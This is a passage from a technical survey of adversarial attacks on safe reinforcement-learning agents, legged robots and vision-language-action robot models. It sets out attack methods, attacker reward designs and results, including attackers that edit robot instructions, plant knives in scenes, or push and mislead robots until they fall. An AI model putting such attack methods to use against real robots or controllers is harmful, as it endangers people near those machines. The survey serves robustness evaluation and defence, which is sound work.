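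The maximum-reward attack kept the return up in four of the six tasks. It cut the return from 447 to 296 in Car-Circle and from 707 to 122 in Drone-Circle, so it wasn't stealthy in either. An optimal maximum-reward attack can't lower the return, because the attacker can always report the true observations and leave the return unchanged. The practical attack must therefore have failed to maximize reward in these two tasks.

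The maximum-cost attack, too, did not always cause the most cost. In Car-Circle, the maximum-reward attack caused more than twice as much, and in Drone-Circle, plain MAD caused the most. Liu and colleagues believe the results depend heavily on how well each critic has learned. They tried three blends of the two objectives, and none was clearly best. The critics are short-sighted in the same way as Robust Sarsa's.

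Agents trained with FOCOPS and CVPO, which enforce the cost limit through different optimisation procedures from PPO-Lagrangian, also failed, though by different amounts. In Car-Run, the maximum-cost attack raised the FOCOPS agent's cost from 0 to 27 and the CVPO agent's from 0.02 to 23. Both are far above the limit of 5 but far below the PPO-Lagrangian agent's 184. In Car-Circle, the CVPO agent's cost reached 98, higher than the PPO-Lagrangian agent's.

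Liu and colleagues also attacked agents trained with SAC-Lagrangian, a method that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied. More variety did not protect them. In Car-Run, the agent with the strongest incentive for variety had a cost of 168 under the maximum-cost attack, while agents with weaker incentives had costs between 42 and 90.

### Why the largest change of action can leave an agent safe

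MAD cut the car's return in Car-Circle by 60%, more than any other attack, but the car's cost stayed just under the limit. The car has to drive round the circle to get near a boundary, so if the attack disrupts its steering so badly that it no longer goes round, it loses its reward but also stays away from the danger. Videos published by Liu and colleagues show the car performing the task badly but remaining inside the permitted area. In Car-Run, MAD slowed the car and left its cost slightly lower than with no attack.

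Restricting MAD to risky states solved this problem in the two car tasks, where it raised the cost from 0.04 to 3.7 and from 4.9 to 21.9. The restricted version caused a higher average cost than plain MAD in only three of the six tasks, and in one of those by a negligible margin, though Liu and colleagues conclude that it is more effective. In Drone-Run, plain MAD caused a cost of 48.3, while the restricted version caused only 1.8, less than random noise did.

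This may be because a disturbed drone is less likely than a disturbed car to slow down harmlessly. If bad commands can endanger the drone from an ordinary state, an attacker who waits for a risky state misses most opportunities. However, the restricted version preserved the return much better, at 635 against 265 in Drone-Circle, so it may still suit an attacker who cares about stealth.

### Computing the worst attack exactly

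Gradient attacks can miss the most harmful observation, so they understate what an attacker could do. For a small enough problem, software can find the worst case exactly. In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) used a model checker, which explores every reachable state of a system and computes the probability of a chosen event. The event can be complex, such as a taxi picking up a passenger and then running out of fuel, whereas an attacker who only reduces the taxi's reward can't control which failure occurs.

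The method considers one feature of the observation at a time:

1. In each state, list every false value of the feature that the budget allows.
2. Find the action that the victim takes for each of these values, and collect the actions in a set.
3. Follow every action in the set to all the states it can lead to, and repeat for those states.
4. Find the choice of actions across all states that gives the event its highest probability.
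5. For each chosen action, look up the false value that produces it.

Suppose a taxi has 3 units of fuel and the attacker may change the reading by up to 2, so the victim can see any reading from 1 to 5. If the victim refuels at readings of 3 or less and drives on at higher ones, the attacker can cause either action, and the model checker computes which is worse in the long run.

Gross and colleagues compared this exact method with two FGSM attacks, one that altered only the single feature and one that altered the whole observation. The table shows how much each attack changed the probability of the event.

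| Event | Altered feature | Exact worst case | FGSM, that feature | FGSM, all features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi drives round for ever with a passenger on board | Job-done flag | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.00 |
| Taxi runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | Fuel | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Collision within 100 steps | Position of one obstacle | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.87 |
| Bankruptcy of a trading agent | Selling price | 0.81 | 0.08 | 0.00 |

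FGSM on all features slightly exceeded the exact figure for collisions because it could alter more of the observation. It achieved nothing in the other three rows, so a tester who relied on it would have thought these agents robust. The taxi must make several good decisions, such as collecting the passenger, before it can run out of fuel with a passenger on board, and an attack that disrupts every decision prevents those too.

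The exact method can also prove that an attack is impossible. The probability that the taxi drives around forever without a passenger stayed at zero for every permitted change to the job-done flag. An attacker with that budget who can alter only that flag therefore cannot make this happen. A failed gradient attack could not have shown this.

This method requires the attacker to know the environment's transition probabilities, and the whole model must fit in a computer's memory. The experiments used a small model, in which a taxi held at most 10 units of fuel and did two jobs. A robot with continuous positions and speeds has far too many states for this method.

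### Attacks that use a written safety rule

Jiang and colleagues also start from a rule in temporal logic, but their attack looks only one step ahead, which makes it practical for continuous systems. With full knowledge of the victim and its surroundings, it works in two stages at each time step:

1. Find the action u′ that would make the safety margin in the next state as small as possible.
2. Find the observation, within the budget, for which the victim's own action comes closest to u′.

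The second stage uses gradients through the victim's network, as PGD does. It also rules out observations that make the goal look further away than it is. This restriction makes the attack stealthy by Jiang and colleagues' definition.

In an invented example, a car must stay at least 5 metres from an obstacle. At each step it reads the gap *g* and moves forward by 0.5(g − 6) metres, so without an attack it approaches a gap of 6 metres and stays safe. An attacker can misreport the gap by up to 2 metres.

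When the gap is 12 metres, the first stage picks the longest advance the motors allow, say 8 metres, but the attacker can't make the car move that far. The most harmful permitted reading is 14 metres, which makes the car advance by 4 metres. If the attacker keeps adding 2 metres to the reading, the true gap shrinks from 12 metres to 8, 6, 5 and then 4.5, which breaks the rule. With a budget of 1 metre or less, the gap would never fall below 5 metres.

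An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can train substitutes for it. Without a model of how the system moves, they can't compute u′, so they use reinforcement learning to train an adversary to satisfy the reversed rule, F¬φ_c, which means "eventually break the safety constraint". They then use the adversary's preferred action as u′. If they don't have the victim's network, they train a substitute agent on the victim's specification and look for observations that work on the substitute. An attacker with neither the model nor the network must still know the safety rule and be able to practise in the environment and alter every sensor.

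Jiang and colleagues tested four systems, each in 500 runs from random starting points. In PointGoal, a simple robot steers past three hazards to a goal. In CarCircle, a car drives round a circle without hitting a wall. The other two are a motor that has to reach a target angle while avoiding two other angles, and a bicycle with a target speed and steering angle. The table gives the percentage of runs that broke the safety rule at the largest budget, ε = 0.15. Without an attack, fewer than 2% of runs broke it.

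| Attack | PointGoal | CarCircle | Motor | Bicycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety attack, full knowledge | 74.6 | 90.4 | 46.0 | 46.2 |
| Safety attack, victim's network only | 62.4 | 32.6 | 41.2 | 38.6 |
| Safety attack, system model only | 52.0 | 26.8 | 24.4 | 35.6 |
| Safety attack, neither | 38.6 | 19.2 | 22.4 | 28.8 |
| Lowering the critic's value | 7.6 | 16.8 | 18.0 | 23.0 |
| Attacker trained to cut reward | 6.8 | 12.0 | 21.2 | 21.2 |
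| MAD | 11.4 | 10.4 | 16.4 | 20.0 |

The last three attacks had no access to the victim's network, so the fair comparison is with the safety attack in the fourth row. In PointGoal, that attack caused more than three times as many violations as MAD, the best of the others. Its advantage was much smaller elsewhere, at 12 runs out of 500 in CarCircle and 6 for the motor, which could easily be chance.

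Knowing the victim's network helped the attacker more than knowing how the system moves, at least at this budget. At the smallest budget, 0.01, knowing how the system moves helped more in all four systems, though by less than 3 percentage points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that knowing the network exactly is of little use at that budget because such a small change to the observation can't produce the action the attacker wants.

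Under the strongest attack in PointGoal, only 19.6% of runs succeeded, mostly because a run ended as soon as the robot broke the rule. Only about 6% of runs ended with neither a violation nor a success.

Jiang and colleagues also attacked agents trained by four constrained optimisation methods, including PPO-Lagrangian. This time they included Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack, with a substitute critic in place of the victim's. It caused more violations than the safety attack that has no access to the victim in 31 of 32 comparisons across two tasks, four training methods and four budgets. Against PPO-Lagrangian in CarCircle at the largest budget, the violation rate was 54.3% under the maximum-cost attack and 22.0% under the safety attack.

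One likely reason is that a critic can rank all the actions the victim could take, while the two-stage attack picks a single target and produces the closest action it can, which may not be the most dangerous one available. Jiang and colleagues didn't run the maximum-cost attack with full access to the victim, so their results don't show which attack is stronger in that setting.

### Attacking some members of a team

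An attacker can use the same two stages against a team of agents, but must choose the agents' target actions together. Suppose two robots are 3 metres apart and must stay at least 1.5 metres apart. If one moves 1 metre towards the other, they are still 2 metres apart, but if both do, they are 1 metre apart and violate the constraint. An attacker who assessed each robot separately would not find this violation.

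*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* calls this effect non-separable safety coupling. It also considers teammates whose observations are accurate and who may compensate, for example by backing away. Its MinMax Attack chooses the compromised agents' actions a_M on the assumption that the other agents respond as helpfully as they can:

$$\max_{a_M} \min_{v_U} \; Q\big(s, \, a_M, \, a_U + v_U\big)$$

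Here a_U are the actions the other agents would normally take, and v_U are their corrections, each limited to a multiple of that agent's usual random variation. The attack then looks for false observations that make the compromised agents act as planned. It assumes the corrections as a precaution, but the teammates' policies are fixed and may not produce them.

The attack raised safety costs more than earlier attacks did while preserving the team's reward, even though the researchers picked the compromised agents at random. They proved an upper bound on the extra cost that grows with the square of the number of compromised agents but only linearly with ε, the limit on how far each observation can be altered. This suggests that compromising more agents may do more harm than altering each one's observations further, but actual harm may not grow at the same rate as the bound.

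### Attacks learned from recordings of safe behaviour

The attacker in *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* needs only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and an environment in which to practise and collect the task reward. The attacker uses these to build three models.

The first is an inferred constraint, a network ĉ that scores how unsafe an observation looks. The attacker trains their own agent, the learner, to do the task for reward. The network learns to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for those from the learner. The attacker then retrains the learner with an extra cost wherever ĉ is positive, and retrains the network on the learner's new behaviour. If the recorded driver never exceeds 50 km/h and the learner gets more reward by driving at 70 km/h, the network learns to give high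 speeds a high score. It may also give a high score to harmless habits of the learner, such as keeping to the left, because its training labels don't mark what is actually unsafe.

The second model is a stand-in for the victim, and the attacker simply uses the finished learner, π′. The third is a network *f* that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action, which the attacker trains on the recordings. During the attack, PGD looks for the change δ that maximises

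$$\hat{c}\big(f(o, \, \pi'(o + \delta))\big)$$

The stand-in for the victim chooses an action based on the false observation, *f* predicts where that action would lead from the true observation, and ĉ scores the predicted result. The attack works only if the real victim reacts to the false observation much as the stand-in did.

The researchers tested the attack on four agents that Liu and colleagues had released, and on an agent in the driving simulator MetaDrive. The driving agent incurred cost only when it drove faster than 10 km/h. The table gives average costs at the smallest and largest of three budgets. Episodes lasted up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in MetaDrive.

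| Task | No attack | Smallest budget | Largest budget | Budgets at which it beat random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | 0.01 | 7.7 | 11.9 | All three |
| CarCircle | 1.14 | 80.6 | 124.8 | All three |
| DroneCircle | 0.16 | 27.2 | 54.8 | All three |
| CarRun | 0.10 | 1.9 | 256.6 | Two of three |
| DroneRun | 0.00 | 8.7 | 256.1 | One of three |

The attack did more harm than random noise in 12 of the 15 cases, all except CarRun at ε = 0.05 and DroneRun at ε = 0.05 and 0.10. In 7 cases, it also did more harm than both of Liu and colleagues' critic-based attacks, which had access to the victim's networks.

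In DroneRun at 0.10, the attack caused a cost of about 66, while random noise caused about 129. The cost reached 267 when the researchers kept the inferred constraint but used gradients through the victim itself. The inferred constraint was therefore good enough here, and the weak point was probably the stand-in, which reacted differently from the victim.

The same network was also trained with shuffled labels to test whether the inferred constraint mattered. In CarCircle at ε = 0.10, again with gradients through the victim, attacks using the real constraint led to a cost of 101, compared with an average of 53 for shuffled labels and 39 for random noise. Roughly half of the harm therefore required no information about safety, since almost any deliberate change to the car's actions caused some violations.

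In a further test on separately trained agents, recordings of a different safe agent worked about as well as the victim's own. They beat random noise in 25 of 33 cases, and the victim's own recordings did so in 19. Both rates are lower than the main experiment's 12 out of 15, which may therefore be an overestimate.

The attack was least reliable on CarRun. It failed against two agents when the attacker used each victim's own recordings, producing costs of 4.9 and 0 at ε = 0.10. When the attacker swapped the two agents' recordings, the costs rose to 102 and 130. An attacker who fails with one set of recordings can therefore try another.

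The researchers argue that task reward can hide the loss of safety. This is nearly true in MetaDrive, where the return fell by at most 4%. They also point out that the return under attack in DroneRun rose with the attack budget, from 829 to 964. But the drone earned 1,137 without an attack, so an operator who knew the normal return could have noticed the drop at any budget.

### A trial on a mobile robot

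The same researchers attacked a small wheeled robot driving round an indoor track. Its policy was trained on the real robot with PPO-Lagrangian and was allowed to exceed a set speed on at most 5% of steps. A separate network compressed each camera image to 128 numbers, and the policy's input was these numbers plus the robot's speed and turning rate. The attacker could change each of these 130 values by up to 0.1.

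The robot left the track in 17 of 19 drives under the demonstration-guided attack, typically after 93 of the planned 300 steps. It stayed on the track in all 20 drives with no interference and in all 5 with random noise of the same size as the attack. Five drives is a small sample, but in a later session the robot also stayed on the track in all 9 drives with random noise twice as large.

With gradients through the stand-in, MAD caused exits in 10 of 25 drives (two variants combined), so the inferred constraint helped an attacker without access to the victim. With gradients through the victim's network, MAD and the demonstration-guided objective each caused exits in all 5 drives. On a narrow track, a large enough steering change may be dangerous in either direction.

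The robot's safety constraint covered speed, while its reward included a penalty for leaving the track, so an attacker trying only to cut reward would also have wanted the 17 exits. The average cost was 65% under attack and 9% without one, but every step the robot didn't drive after an exit counted toward the cost. A robot that obeyed every limit and left the track at step 93 would have a cost of 69%. The trial shows that the attack can crash a real robot, but it provides little evidence about whether the attack made the robot break its speed limit.

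The attacker in this trial altered the compressed values inside the robot's software. The trial didn't test whether an attacker could produce the same values by changing what the camera saw. That would be harder, because the attacker would need a physical scene that the network compresses to the right 128 numbers.

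## How pushes, commands and disturbances make an agent unsafe

An agent with accurate readings can still break its safety rule if something pushes it or someone sends it dangerous commands. The harm may come well after the push. If an attacker pushes a car forward while it brakes, the car can stay behind a stop line for several more time steps and then slide over it. Whether a state is safe under attack therefore depends on every path that could follow from it.

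### The safety value of a state

Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Safe Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Disturbances*, do this with a safety value function. They start from the margin h(x), which is zero or more in a safe state, and define

$$V_h^*(x) = \max_{\pi} \min_{\mu} \min_{t} \; h(x_t), \qquad x_0 = x$$

Here π is the agent's policy and μ is the rule by which the attacker picks a disturbance in each state. The safety value is the smallest margin on the whole future path if the agent does everything it can to stay safe and the attacker does everything they can to prevent it. It satisfies a recursion:

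$$V_h^*(x) = \min\Big\{ h(x), \; \max_{u} \min_{a} V_h^*(x') \Big\}$$

where *u* is the agent's action, *a* is the disturbance and x′ is the state that results. The recursion for return adds rewards up, but this one only takes minimums, so a large margin later can't make up for a negative one now. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions*, call it the Isaacs equation. They point out that it favours the attacker, who chooses *a* after the agent has chosen *u*.

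The robust invariant set contains every state whose safety value is zero or more. If the system starts in this set, some policy can keep it safe forever against any allowed disturbance. Otherwise, the worst disturbance will eventually cause it to break the constraint, whatever the agent does.

Suppose a car is approaching a stop line, and h is its distance to the line in metres, which becomes negative once it has crossed. At each step the brakes can reduce its speed by 2 metres per step, an attacker can push from behind and add 1 back, and the car then moves at its new speed. It starts 5 metres from the line at a speed of 4. Without pushes it slows to 2, then to 0, and stops 3 metres short of the line. If the attacker pushes at every step, this happens instead:

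| Step | Speed | Distance to the line, h | Safety value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The recursion gives the last column, working up from the bottom row. The stopped car stays 1 metre past the line, so its value is −1. Each earlier row takes the smaller of its own h and the value in the row below. The car brakes as hard as it can throughout and obeys the rule for the first three rows, but it never has enough room to stop. At speed *v* a pushed car needs v(v − 1)/2 metres to stop, and the robust invariant set consists of the states with at least that much distance left. At speed 4, that is 6 metres.

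A trained agent is easier to attack because it may not take the safest action. The relevant safety value is then that of the agent's own policy, which satisfies the same recursion without the maximum over *u*. A car 20 metres from the line at speed 4 is well inside the robust invariant set, but if its policy never brakes, it will cross the line even without an attacker.

A robot with dozens of coordinates has too many states for a table, so Li, Hu and colleagues train neural networks to approximate the safety value, the agent's safest policy and the worst disturbance. They first had to modify the recursion, because it has false solutions. For example, if h never falls below −10, then a value of −10 in every state satisfies it. Their version mixes in a little of the current margin:

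$$V_h(x) = (1 - \gamma_h)\,h(x) + \gamma_h \min\Big\{ h(x), \; \max_{u} \min_{a} V_h(x') \Big\}$$

With γ_h below 1 this has only one solution, which approaches the true safety value as γ_h approaches 1.

### Forces against agents with safety training

In their paper on dual robustness, Li and colleagues used a trained attacker of this kind against two types of safe agent, one trained with SAC-Lagrangian and one with RAC, which learns a safety value without accounting for disturbances. The tasks were to move a cart while keeping its pole within 0.2 radians (about 11°) of upright, to keep a racing car between two boundaries, and to make a two-legged robot walk without tilting or crouching too far. In the cart task, the attacker could push half as hard as the agent.

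Both agents kept to their constraints without interference but broke them under attack. The attacker had trained against a third agent, which Li and colleagues had designed to be robust. An attacker trained against these two agents might have done more damage.

Oh and colleagues pushed a simulated Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with forces of up to 50 newtons at any point on its torso. They counted a trial as a failure if a corner of the torso came within 10 cm of the ground. The robot's ordinary route-following controller stayed safe in 16% of 50 trials. A filter that overrides the controller only at the last moment raised this to 38%, and one that limits how fast the safety value may fall raised it to 100%. But the second filter predicts each push using the same attacker network that delivered the pushes in the test, so a new attacker might still defeat it.

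### An attacker who earns reward for falls

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, attacked two controllers for ANYmal, a four-legged robot that weighs about 50 kg. One was a simple controller, a small network that reads only the robot's own motion and joints. The other, called the field controller here, also reads the height of the terrain and has a memory. A team used it to win the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest for robots in tunnels and caves.

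The attacker could use up to three routes: the speed commands that a user sends to the robot, the robot's estimate of its own orientation, and outside forces. They trained a network with PPO to maximise the sum of

$$-1 + c_1 g_z + c_2(\omega_x^2 + \omega_y^2) + c_3 \sum_j \max\Big(0, \frac{|\tau_j|}{\tau_{\lim,j}} - 1\Big)$$

over the steps before the robot fails, which means falling over or hitting its body on something. The attacker loses 1 for every step that the robot survives. The other terms give partial credit for tilting the body (g_z), shaking it (the turning rates ω) and driving motor torques τ beyond their limits.

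An attacker trained on this reward alone tends to jump between the extreme values it is allowed, which real sensor errors rarely do. Shi and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the size of the attacker's network weights, which limits how sharply its output can change when the robot's state changes a little. They also set limits for the field controller from experience with real robots:

| What the attacker changes | Limit |
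|---|---|
| Commanded speed, forwards and sideways | ±0.5 m/s |
| Commanded turning rate | ±0.5 rad/s |
| Error in roll, pitch and yaw | ±3° |
| Force on the feet | ±15 N |

Each value could change by at most a tenth of its limit per 0.02-second step, so an orientation error of 3° took 0.2 seconds to build up. Even without an attack, the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes wrong by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor.

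### Random pushes, human volunteers and a learned attacker

In the first test, the simple controller walked across flat ground at 0.4 m/s while the attacker pushed its body with up to 100 newtons, about a fifth of the robot's weight, along each horizontal axis. Shi and colleagues compared the attacker with four standard tests: one constant push, random pushes every two seconds, full-strength pushes in random directions every two seconds, and a single blow lasting 0.2 seconds. The standard tests caused no falls in 1,000 trials, while the learned attacker made the robot fall every time.

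A thousand trials without a fall are good evidence that random pushes of this size topple the robot less than about 0.3% of the time. But the learned attacker chooses each push based on what the robot is doing at that moment, and random pushing is very unlikely to produce the same sequence of pushes.

Recent work on humanoids still uses fixed pushes. *ADP* (2026) reports that its controller stayed upright in 91.4% of trials with pushes from four directions. *HAFO* (2025) describes pushes from eight directions that grow stronger until the robot loses its balance. These tests measure how hard a push the robot can withstand, but they can miss a harmful sequence of weaker pushes.

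The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) cites the ANYmal study as evidence that attackers can exploit the moments in a robot's stride when it is least stable. This is plausible, but Shi and colleagues didn't test the effect of timing separately. In one of their experiments, the attacker succeeded even though it couldn't see the robot's joints and changed its output only five times a second, so precise timing may not be necessary against the simple controller.

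In that experiment, a hundred volunteers with a background in robotics each had five minutes to topple the simulated robot. They used joysticks to push it with up to 100 newtons and to override its sideways and turning commands. Three succeeded, and the robot survived for an average of 4.0, 5.8 and 11.5 seconds against them. The learned attacker needed 1.38 seconds, or about seven changes of output, though it had been trained in simulation beforehand.

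The learned attacker also caused more violent falls. The robot rolled at 5.04 radians per second, compared with 1.53 to 2.80 in falls the volunteers caused. Roll rate is only a rough guide to damage. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead scores the falls of pushed humanoids by energy, force and motor load.

### Three degrees of error on a real robot

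Within the limits in the table, the field controller withstood malicious commands, false orientation and foot forces when each was used alone. Every attack that combined two or all three succeeded. Shi and colleagues argue that this resembles real accidents, in which a well-developed controller usually fails because several things go wrong at once.

They tried one combination, false orientation with malicious commands, on the real robot. They left out the forces because they couldn't reproduce them accurately outside the simulation. With errors of up to 3°, the real robot lost its balance on flat ground, as the simulated one had. When they scaled the same attack down to 2°, the robot stayed upright in both simulation and reality. However, an attack trained with a limit of 2° might still work.

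These errors are realistic in size, but it is much less certain how often the robot would meet such a sequence by chance, together with equally unfavorable commands.

In simulation, an attacker that could see the terrain attacked at once on flat ground, but near stairs it first turned the robot towards the edge and then toppled it. Changing the weights in the attacker's reward produced other failures, such as the body hitting a front leg or a knee motor exceeding its torque limit. Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot run by a model predictive controller, which plans movements from equations instead of using a trained policy, so the weakness isn't unique to neural networks.

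### Why cutting the robot's reward didn't make it fall

Shi and colleagues also varied the attacker's reward to find out which parts mattered. In one version, the attacker earned the negative of the standard walking reward used to train the simple controller.

| Attacker's reward | Training iterations until it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 240 | Yes |
| Negative of the robot's reward | 320 | No |
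| Full reward without the −1 per step | 280 | No |
| Full reward without tilt and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| Full reward without motor torque | 720 | Yes |

The attacker whose reward was the negative of the robot's made the robot follow commands badly and use more torque, but never made it fall. This is because a fall ends the episode, which stops the penalties the robot gets at every step for walking badly.

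Suppose an episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, and the attacker can make the robot walk so badly that it earns −0.5 per step. Its return is −500 if it stays upright throughout, but −50 if it falls after 100 steps, ending the episode, so an attacker who wants a low return has to keep it upright. The attacker would instead want it to fall if even the worst walking they can cause earns a positive reward, or if a fall carries a large enough penalty.

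The attacker in the third row of the table also failed, which is more surprising because it earned reward for tilting, shaking and overloading the robot, all of which sound dangerous. It probably failed for a similar reason, since it keeps earning reward as long as the robot shakes but earns nothing more after a fall. The tilt, shaking and torque terms sped up the attacker's learning, but only the loss of 1 per step gave it a clear incentive to end the episode.

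The result therefore doesn't carry over to every robot. In the pole-balancing task that Jiang and colleagues tested, cutting the reward did make the controller fail. Otomo, Kera and Kawamoto (2022) provide another example in *Adversarial joint attacks on legged robots*, where they multiplied each motor's torque by its own fixed factor and searched for the factors that reduced the reward most. At the largest budget, the factors ranged from 0.5 to 1.5.

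The four-legged Ant tended to fall. Its reward is its forward speed plus 1, minus penalties for torque and impacts, so it loses a lot of reward when it stops moving forward. Some of the loss may have come directly from the torque penalty, because the attack increased some of the torques. The two-legged Humanoid kept its reward at every budget, although a fall would end its bonus of 5 per step. An attacker may therefore be unable to cause a fall even when a fall would greatly reduce the reward.

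The ANYmal result shows that a robot can pass a test against a reward attack and still fall under an attack that has the same limits but is designed to make it fall. Reward attacks aren't harmless in general, though, because Li and colleagues also found that an attacker trained to reduce reward could make the SAC-Lagrangian and RAC agents break their constraints.

### Training on the attack, then attacking again

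Shi and colleagues then trained the field controller further. In 5% of cases, the simulated robot faced the learned attacker instead of random disturbances. The attacker could use all three routes. They kept the share of attacks low because too many can make a controller overcautious.

The improved controller kept its balance on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where the original quickly lost it. New attackers failed against it at every tested limit on the orientation error, up to 5°. They failed in simulation and on the real robot, even when an operator also pushed it. On four kinds of terrain, the average error in following speed commands changed by less than 0.01 m/s, so the extra robustness had little effect on ordinary walking.

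An experiment on the simple controller shows why a failed second attack doesn't prove that a controller is safe. The first attacker could push the robot sideways in only one direction. After the controller had trained against those pushes, a new attacker who could push in both directions made it fall again, mostly by using the direction the first attacker couldn't use. Shi and colleagues created this gap deliberately, but nobody knows where the gaps are in a real controller, and they acknowledge that their method may miss some. Random pushes during training didn't close the gaps, although they increased the force that a learned attacker needed.

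### Newer attacks that record harm separately

Many newer studies of attacks on robots still mainly measure how badly the robot performs. *Keep on Going* (2025) describes an attacker who alters a humanoid's sensor readings and motor commands at a few critical moments to degrade its performance. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) covers attacks on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It reports failed tasks and errors of 19% to 27% in the robot's position. An error of that size might endanger someone standing next to the robot, even if it would be harmless in an empty room.

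Some studies count harm separately from failure to finish the task. In *Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (Benaharon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI coding agents wrote programs that attacked or defended a robot's software. In the driving tests, a simulated car running the Autoware driving software had to cover 60 metres of empty road. In 40 runs with both an attack and a defence active, the car reached the goal 18 times, ran out of time 16 times and collided 6 times.

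Recording only whether the car arrived would have made all 22 failures look the same. The attackers earned more for a collision than for a delay, but they caused more delays than collisions, for example by lowering the speed limit to zero or sending a false signal that the car had arrived. In one collision, the attacker sent its own driving commands. The defence program treated these as a sign that another program was in control, so it stopped intervening.

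The same researchers attacked a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid, which had to walk 3 metres with a fixed walking policy. Without a defence, 30 of 40 attacks stopped it from reaching its goal. One attack made it fall by slowly increasing a false tilt reading, which got past a filter that rejected only readings above 0.35 radians (20°). After the defence lowered this limit to 0.22 radians (13°), the robot reached its goal in two of three runs. The score for failed runs measured only how far the robot had walked, so it didn't separate falls from harmless detours.

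*ReasonBreak* (2026) reports attacks that alter the text given to vision-language-action (VLA) models that drive cars. The attacks are meant to change the model's reasoning or route, but the paper also records collisions, driving off the road and driving in the wrong lane.

In *SABER*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) train a separate attacker for each of three aims. Each attacker is a small language model that edits a robot's written instruction, for example by changing a word or adding a clause. It has no access to the internals of the robot's VLA model. One attacker earns reward when the robot fails its task, another when the robot takes too long, and a third when the robot commits more violations, such as collisions, excessive force or movements beyond its joint limits.

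Across six VLA models in simulated household tasks, the first attacker reduced task completion from 93.9% to 73.3%. The third raised violations by 33% on average, but the effect varied greatly between groups of tasks:

| Group of tasks | Violations per episode, no attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 601 | 638 |
| Object | 685 | 680 |
| Goal | 272 | 704 |
| Long | 913 | 1,269 |

For one model, violations in the Spatial tasks fell from 476 to 130. Wu and colleagues suggest that an altered instruction can occasionally lead a robot to a safer plan. The counts are also a poor measure of how serious the violations were. Many must have been minor, because the robots averaged 618 violations in episodes of about 184 actions even without an attack.

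In other benchmarks, too, robots often break safety rules when nobody is attacking them. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) gives examples of robots that complete their task but hit something too hard or knock a nearby object out of place. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham and Le, 2026) found a similar gap between success and safety in robots that follow spoken-style directions through buildings. A simple guard against collisions raised the share of successful runs without a collision by 4 to 12 percentage points. An attack's effect on safety therefore has to be measured against the robot's normal rate of violations.

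Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RedVLA*, attacked VLA models by changing the robot's surroundings. Their attacker adds one hazardous object to the scene, such as a knife, and leaves the camera images and the instruction unaltered. The aim is to cause as much safety cost as possible while the robot can still do its task. The method has three steps:

1. Record the path of the robot's hand during normal runs, and place the object where the hand moves or grasps.
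2. Run the robot and find where its hand comes closest to the object, or where it closes its gripper nearest to it.
3. Move the object a little towards that point, and repeat up to ten times until the robot does something unsafe.

Against π0.5, the most vulnerable of six models, the attack caused the intended unsafe behaviour in 95.5% of simulated runs, and the robot completed its task in 62.1%. The robot must therefore have done both in more than half of the runs. A test counting only completed tasks would have recorded those runs as successes.

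More capable models were often less safe. Without an attack, OpenVLA completed 76.5% of its tasks, and it behaved unsafely in 64.9% of attacked runs. Its improved version, OpenVLA-OFT, completed 97.1% of its tasks and behaved unsafely in 90.5% of attacked runs. This is likely because some unsafe actions also require skill, since a robot has to reach for the right object before it can pick up a knife lying on top of it.

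The researchers also tested two of the models on real robot arms, which had completed three simple tasks more than 90% of the time. When a knife was on the target object or cups were in the way, the arms grasped the knife or knocked over the cups in more than 80% of trials.

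## Why agents trained without an adversary are vulnerable

Most of the victim agents in these experiments performed well until they were attacked. Five explanations for this vulnerability are common in the literature, and several can apply to the same agent.

| Explanation | Which aim it helps to explain |
|---|---|
| The policy's actions change sharply when its input changes slightly | Both |
| Training covers few of the situations an attacker can create | Both |
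| Small errors grow as the agent and its surroundings respond to each other | Reward in experiments, safety only by inference |
| Constrained training pushes the agent up to its safety limit | Safety |
| Different agents have similar weaknesses, so one attack works on many | Reward in Atari games, safety on less evidence |

### Policies that change sharply with their input

A small false reading can only do harm if it changes what the agent does. Liu and colleagues turned this into a bound on the added cost. They call a policy L-Lipschitz if moving the observation by a distance *d* changes the action probabilities by at most L × d in total variation distance. Suppose the attacker falsifies one observation, within the budget ε, and then stops. The bound follows in four steps:

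1. The false reading affects the cost only through the action, so the added cost is the sum over all actions of [π(a|ν(s)) − π(a|s)] × Q_c(s, a).
2. No action has a higher Q_c than the worst one, so this sum is at most 2D × max Q_c, where D is the total variation distance between the action probabilities with and without the attack.
3. The observation moves by at most ε, so D is at most Lε.
4. Let C_m be the largest cost of a single step, and p_s the highest probability, over all actions, of entering an unsafe state next. The next step then contributes at most p_s C_m to Q_c, and all later steps together contribute at most γC_m/(1 − γ).

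Together these give

$$\text{added cost} \le 2L\varepsilon\left(p_s C_m + \frac{\gamma C_m}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

With L = 1, ε = 0.05, C_m = 1, γ = 0.995 and p_s = 0.1, the attacker can shift at most 5% of the action probability. The bound for a single false reading is then 2 × 0.05 × (0.1 + 199) = 19.9, about four times the cost limit of 5.

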